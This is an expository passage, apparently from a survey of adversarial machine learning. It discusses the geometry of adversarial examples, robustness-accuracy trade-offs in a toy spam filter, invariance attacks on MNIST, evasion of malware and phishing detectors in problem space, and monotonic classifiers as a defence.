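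The limit is looser for real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is an average L2 distance of 6.59 away from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors gathered at the far end of a high-variance direction are far from most digits. Networks could therefore become much harder to evade on MNIST before their error rate had to fall.

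*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later theorems with more general assumptions. One shows that every classifier has adversarial examples if a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed variables. Another reaches the same conclusion, even for perfect classifiers, if the images lie in a unit cube and no region of it is too densely populated. Photographs occupy such a small part of the cube that the density limit would have to be enormous, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about them. The review also finds that these studies don't directly settle how the number of input dimensions produces adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin had already shown, by enlarging images of digits, that extra pixels alone needn't make evasion easier.

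Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that when data fill only a thin surface in the input space, many directions lead off that surface, and a classifier can be right on it but wrong just beside it. They prove that adversarial training, which protects a ball around each training point, uses samples inefficiently in this situation, and that robustness in one norm can reduce robustness in another.

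### How much accuracy a robust boundary gives up

In the example with equally common classes, the boundary at 0 is best for every budget below 1, so resisting attack does not reduce accuracy. It does when one class is rarer. Suppose the positive class is spam and makes up a tenth of all messages. Without an attack, the boundary with the lowest error is at 0.27, closer to the spam. If attackers can shift messages of both classes by e, the best boundary is at 0.27/(1 − e), which is 0.55 for e = 0.5.

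| Boundary chosen for | Position | Error without attack | Spam missed when spammers shift by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.27 | 1.2% | 33% |
| shifts of 0.5 in both classes | 0.55 | 1.9% | 54% |
| shifts of 0.5 in spam only | 0.12 | 1.5% | 22% |

Training a spam filter against attacks on both classes makes it worse against spammers, because it lets through some of the rare spam to protect ordinary mail that nobody is attacking. The defender has to model who attacks as well as how much they can change their messages.

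Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded how far the boundary has to move in general. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs, with the classifier that has the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, the regions that the two classifiers label positive differ by a distance of at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result holds for attacks in any norm, but it requires the difference between the class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so that the best boundary is clearly defined. In the spam example, the boundary moves by about 0.27ε for small ε, which fits the bound for smooth boundaries.

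The bound limits a distance, not an error rate, although a small movement changes few labels if few inputs lie near the boundary. It also assumes that the classifier can take any shape. Morris and colleagues cite earlier examples in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, and Nakkiran's interpretation that linear classifiers are too simple. With finite data, their result requires about 1/ε^(Cd) examples for d features, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10,000 examples with two features and 10²⁰ with ten. The theorem therefore shows that a classifier can in principle be robust without losing much accuracy, but it offers no practical guarantee for a filter with thousands of features.

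### Margins that are too large

A wide margin can itself cause errors. If a classifier gives every input within distance e of x the same label, and the true class changes somewhere inside that distance, the classifier is wrong there. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, in which the classifier's label changes but the true class doesn't.

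They tested robust MNIST classifiers on digits altered to look like other digits. An automated method moved 100 test digits towards the most similar digit of another class, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

| Permitted change | Automated alterations that succeeded | Alterations by hand that succeeded |
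|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (L0; median 25 in successful cases) | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the classifiers was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under every L-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations of that size, it agreed with the original label 96% of the time but with the human labellers only 63%. On the alterations made by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it is based on the original labels, which count as correct even when people see a different digit.

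Classifiers more resistant to ordinary attacks did worse. On successful alterations of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. A network trained against changes of 0.2 also did worse than the undefended one on larger alterations, of 0.3 and more.

These results imply a smaller maximum margin than Yang and colleagues measured. The closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which seems to allow a margin of 0.37. But people see a different digit in some images that differ from the original by at most 0.3, so no classifier that agrees with people on both images of such a pair can have a margin above 0.15 on both. This can't be seen from MNIST alone because its digits are centred and cleaned, and it lacks the ambiguous images between them.

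They also bear on the test of the convex polytope machine. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that changing 28 pixels is not enough to make a 2 look like a 6. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that pair, because they could aim for any other digit, but a median of 25 pixels was enough in most of their cases. Some of the apparent robustness to large L0 changes, such as the hardened trees' median of 30 pixels, may therefore be a failure to notice that the digit has changed.

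Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one image with a pineapple, using an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is barely visible. If a classifier's label stays the same under every change of that size, it will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but if some of those changes can alter the label, noise may alter it too. They also cite a finding that L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual attack size, can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

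Choosing a better distance is difficult because finding one aligned with the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any other input. With such a distance, a classifier could store one example per class and label everything else correctly by its nearest example. Training on rotated and shifted digits made their networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than the undefended network.

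An attacker can exploit a margin that is too large by starting from a harmless input. Suppose a filter accepts a genuine invoice and everything within a wide margin around it. If changing the account number makes the invoice fraudulent, the altered invoice is still within that margin, so the filter accepts it.

### Edits that no norm measures

Shifting an image sideways takes an attacker almost no effort but produces a large change in every norm. Suppose a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and three wide, sits on a black background. Shifting it by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The L0 distance is 40, the L2 distance is 6.3 and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, yet a person sees the same stroke. An L0 budget large enough to cover this shift would also cover the 25-pixel alterations that turn one digit into another.

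In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that rotations and shifts fool advanced image classifiers. Training on rotated and shifted images helped only a little, but training against the worst of several such changes and combining predictions over several versions of the input helped much more. Following the gradient of the loss doesn't reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so a defender who tests this way may overestimate the classifier's resistance.

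In malware and phishing detection, the attacker edits a program or a web page, and the detector converts the result into features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* describes four constraints on such edits. The attacker must be able to make them automatically, and the edited object must still do its job, look plausible to a person and survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. She usually can't compute an object from a chosen feature vector, so she can't simply carry out the nearest evasion that a distance formula gives. Her edits also cause "side-effect features", changes she didn't seek but has to accept, which may help or hurt her.

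The constraints can make evasion harder than the margin suggests, because many nearby feature vectors correspond to no working program. But a single edit can also change many features at once. Inserting one borrowed piece of harmless code that adds 200 features may be enough to cross a margin of 15. For this reason, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* treats a limit on the number of changed features as less relevant for real programs. In its tests, creating an evasive Android app took minutes on average.

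Adding harmless content has defeated detectors in several fields. Herzog and colleagues recount that one group evaded the phishing classifier then used in Chrome by adding features typical of harmless pages. Another group added content to malicious PDF files, which reduced the detector PDFrate's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. The malicious evidence was still present in both cases.

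An edit can also leave the feature vector unchanged, because Android detectors usually record only features from a list fixed during training. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year, and a list of 10,000 features covered a median of 27% of each app's features. Two apps that differ only in unlisted features are at distance zero in every norm, although one may contain malicious components that the other lacks.

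More recent work on phishing supports the concern. Montaruli (2025), in *Adversarial Challenges and Defenses in ML-driven Cybersecurity Systems*, altered the code of phishing pages without changing how they worked or looked, and completely evaded state-of-the-art detectors. He concludes that many detectors that seem robust in standard evaluations fail under realistic attacks. Because the altered pages looked the same as the originals, a distance based on appearance would have been zero, while a distance between features could have been large.

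### Monotonic classifiers

When an attacker can add features without effort, no finite margin makes those additions difficult. With a monotonic classifier, additions can't lower the malware score, so they don't help the attacker evade detection, even if the original score was only just above the threshold.

If the toy spam filter's score, 4·x1 − 3·x2 − 6, loses its negative term for ordinary words, it becomes 4·x1 − 6, and adding such words no longer helps the attacker. But a genuine message with two suspicious words and five ordinary ones, which used to score −13, now scores 2, so the filter blocks it. To let it through, the defender has to raise the threshold, which also lets some spam through. According to Herzog and colleagues, Incer and co-authors regarded the drop of about 13% in their monotonic detector's detection rate in 2018 as a trade-off for security.

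Herzog and colleagues reduce this drawback by changing how the detector combines evidence. If one malicious feature contributes 3 and each harmless one contributes −1, four harmless features bring a linear detector's total down to −1, but the largest single contribution is still 3. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position, so adding a feature can only raise these values or leave them unchanged. A monotonic classifier then turns them into a score. Because MalSets uses a general text encoder for the conversion, it can also use features that never appeared in training.

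They also cite a proof that a classifier resists every addition if and only if it is monotonic. The features must be monotonic too. Suppose a filter measures the share of suspicious words in a message. Adding 88 ordinary words to a message with ten suspicious and two ordinary ones reduces that share from 83% to 10%, so a monotonic classifier that relies on it can still be fooled. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives histograms as an example of features that usually fail this requirement.

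That paper describes two ways to build a robust detector. The defender can use any classifier with only features that are hard for the attacker to modify, or a monotonic classifier with only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease. The paper proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features, and proposes a method that learns this processing together with the classifier. The guarantee depends on a correct list of what the attacker can do.

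The margin matters again when the attacker can also remove features. Suppose a monotonic linear detector uses binary features and gives a program a score of 5, and the features that the attacker can remove have weights of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8. Removing the first three lowers the score to 0.5, so the attacker has to remove all four to evade the detector, and adding content doesn't reduce the number of removals needed. If the program needs the feature with weight 2 to work, removing the other three leaves a score of 1.7, and the attacker can't evade the detector by adding or removing features.
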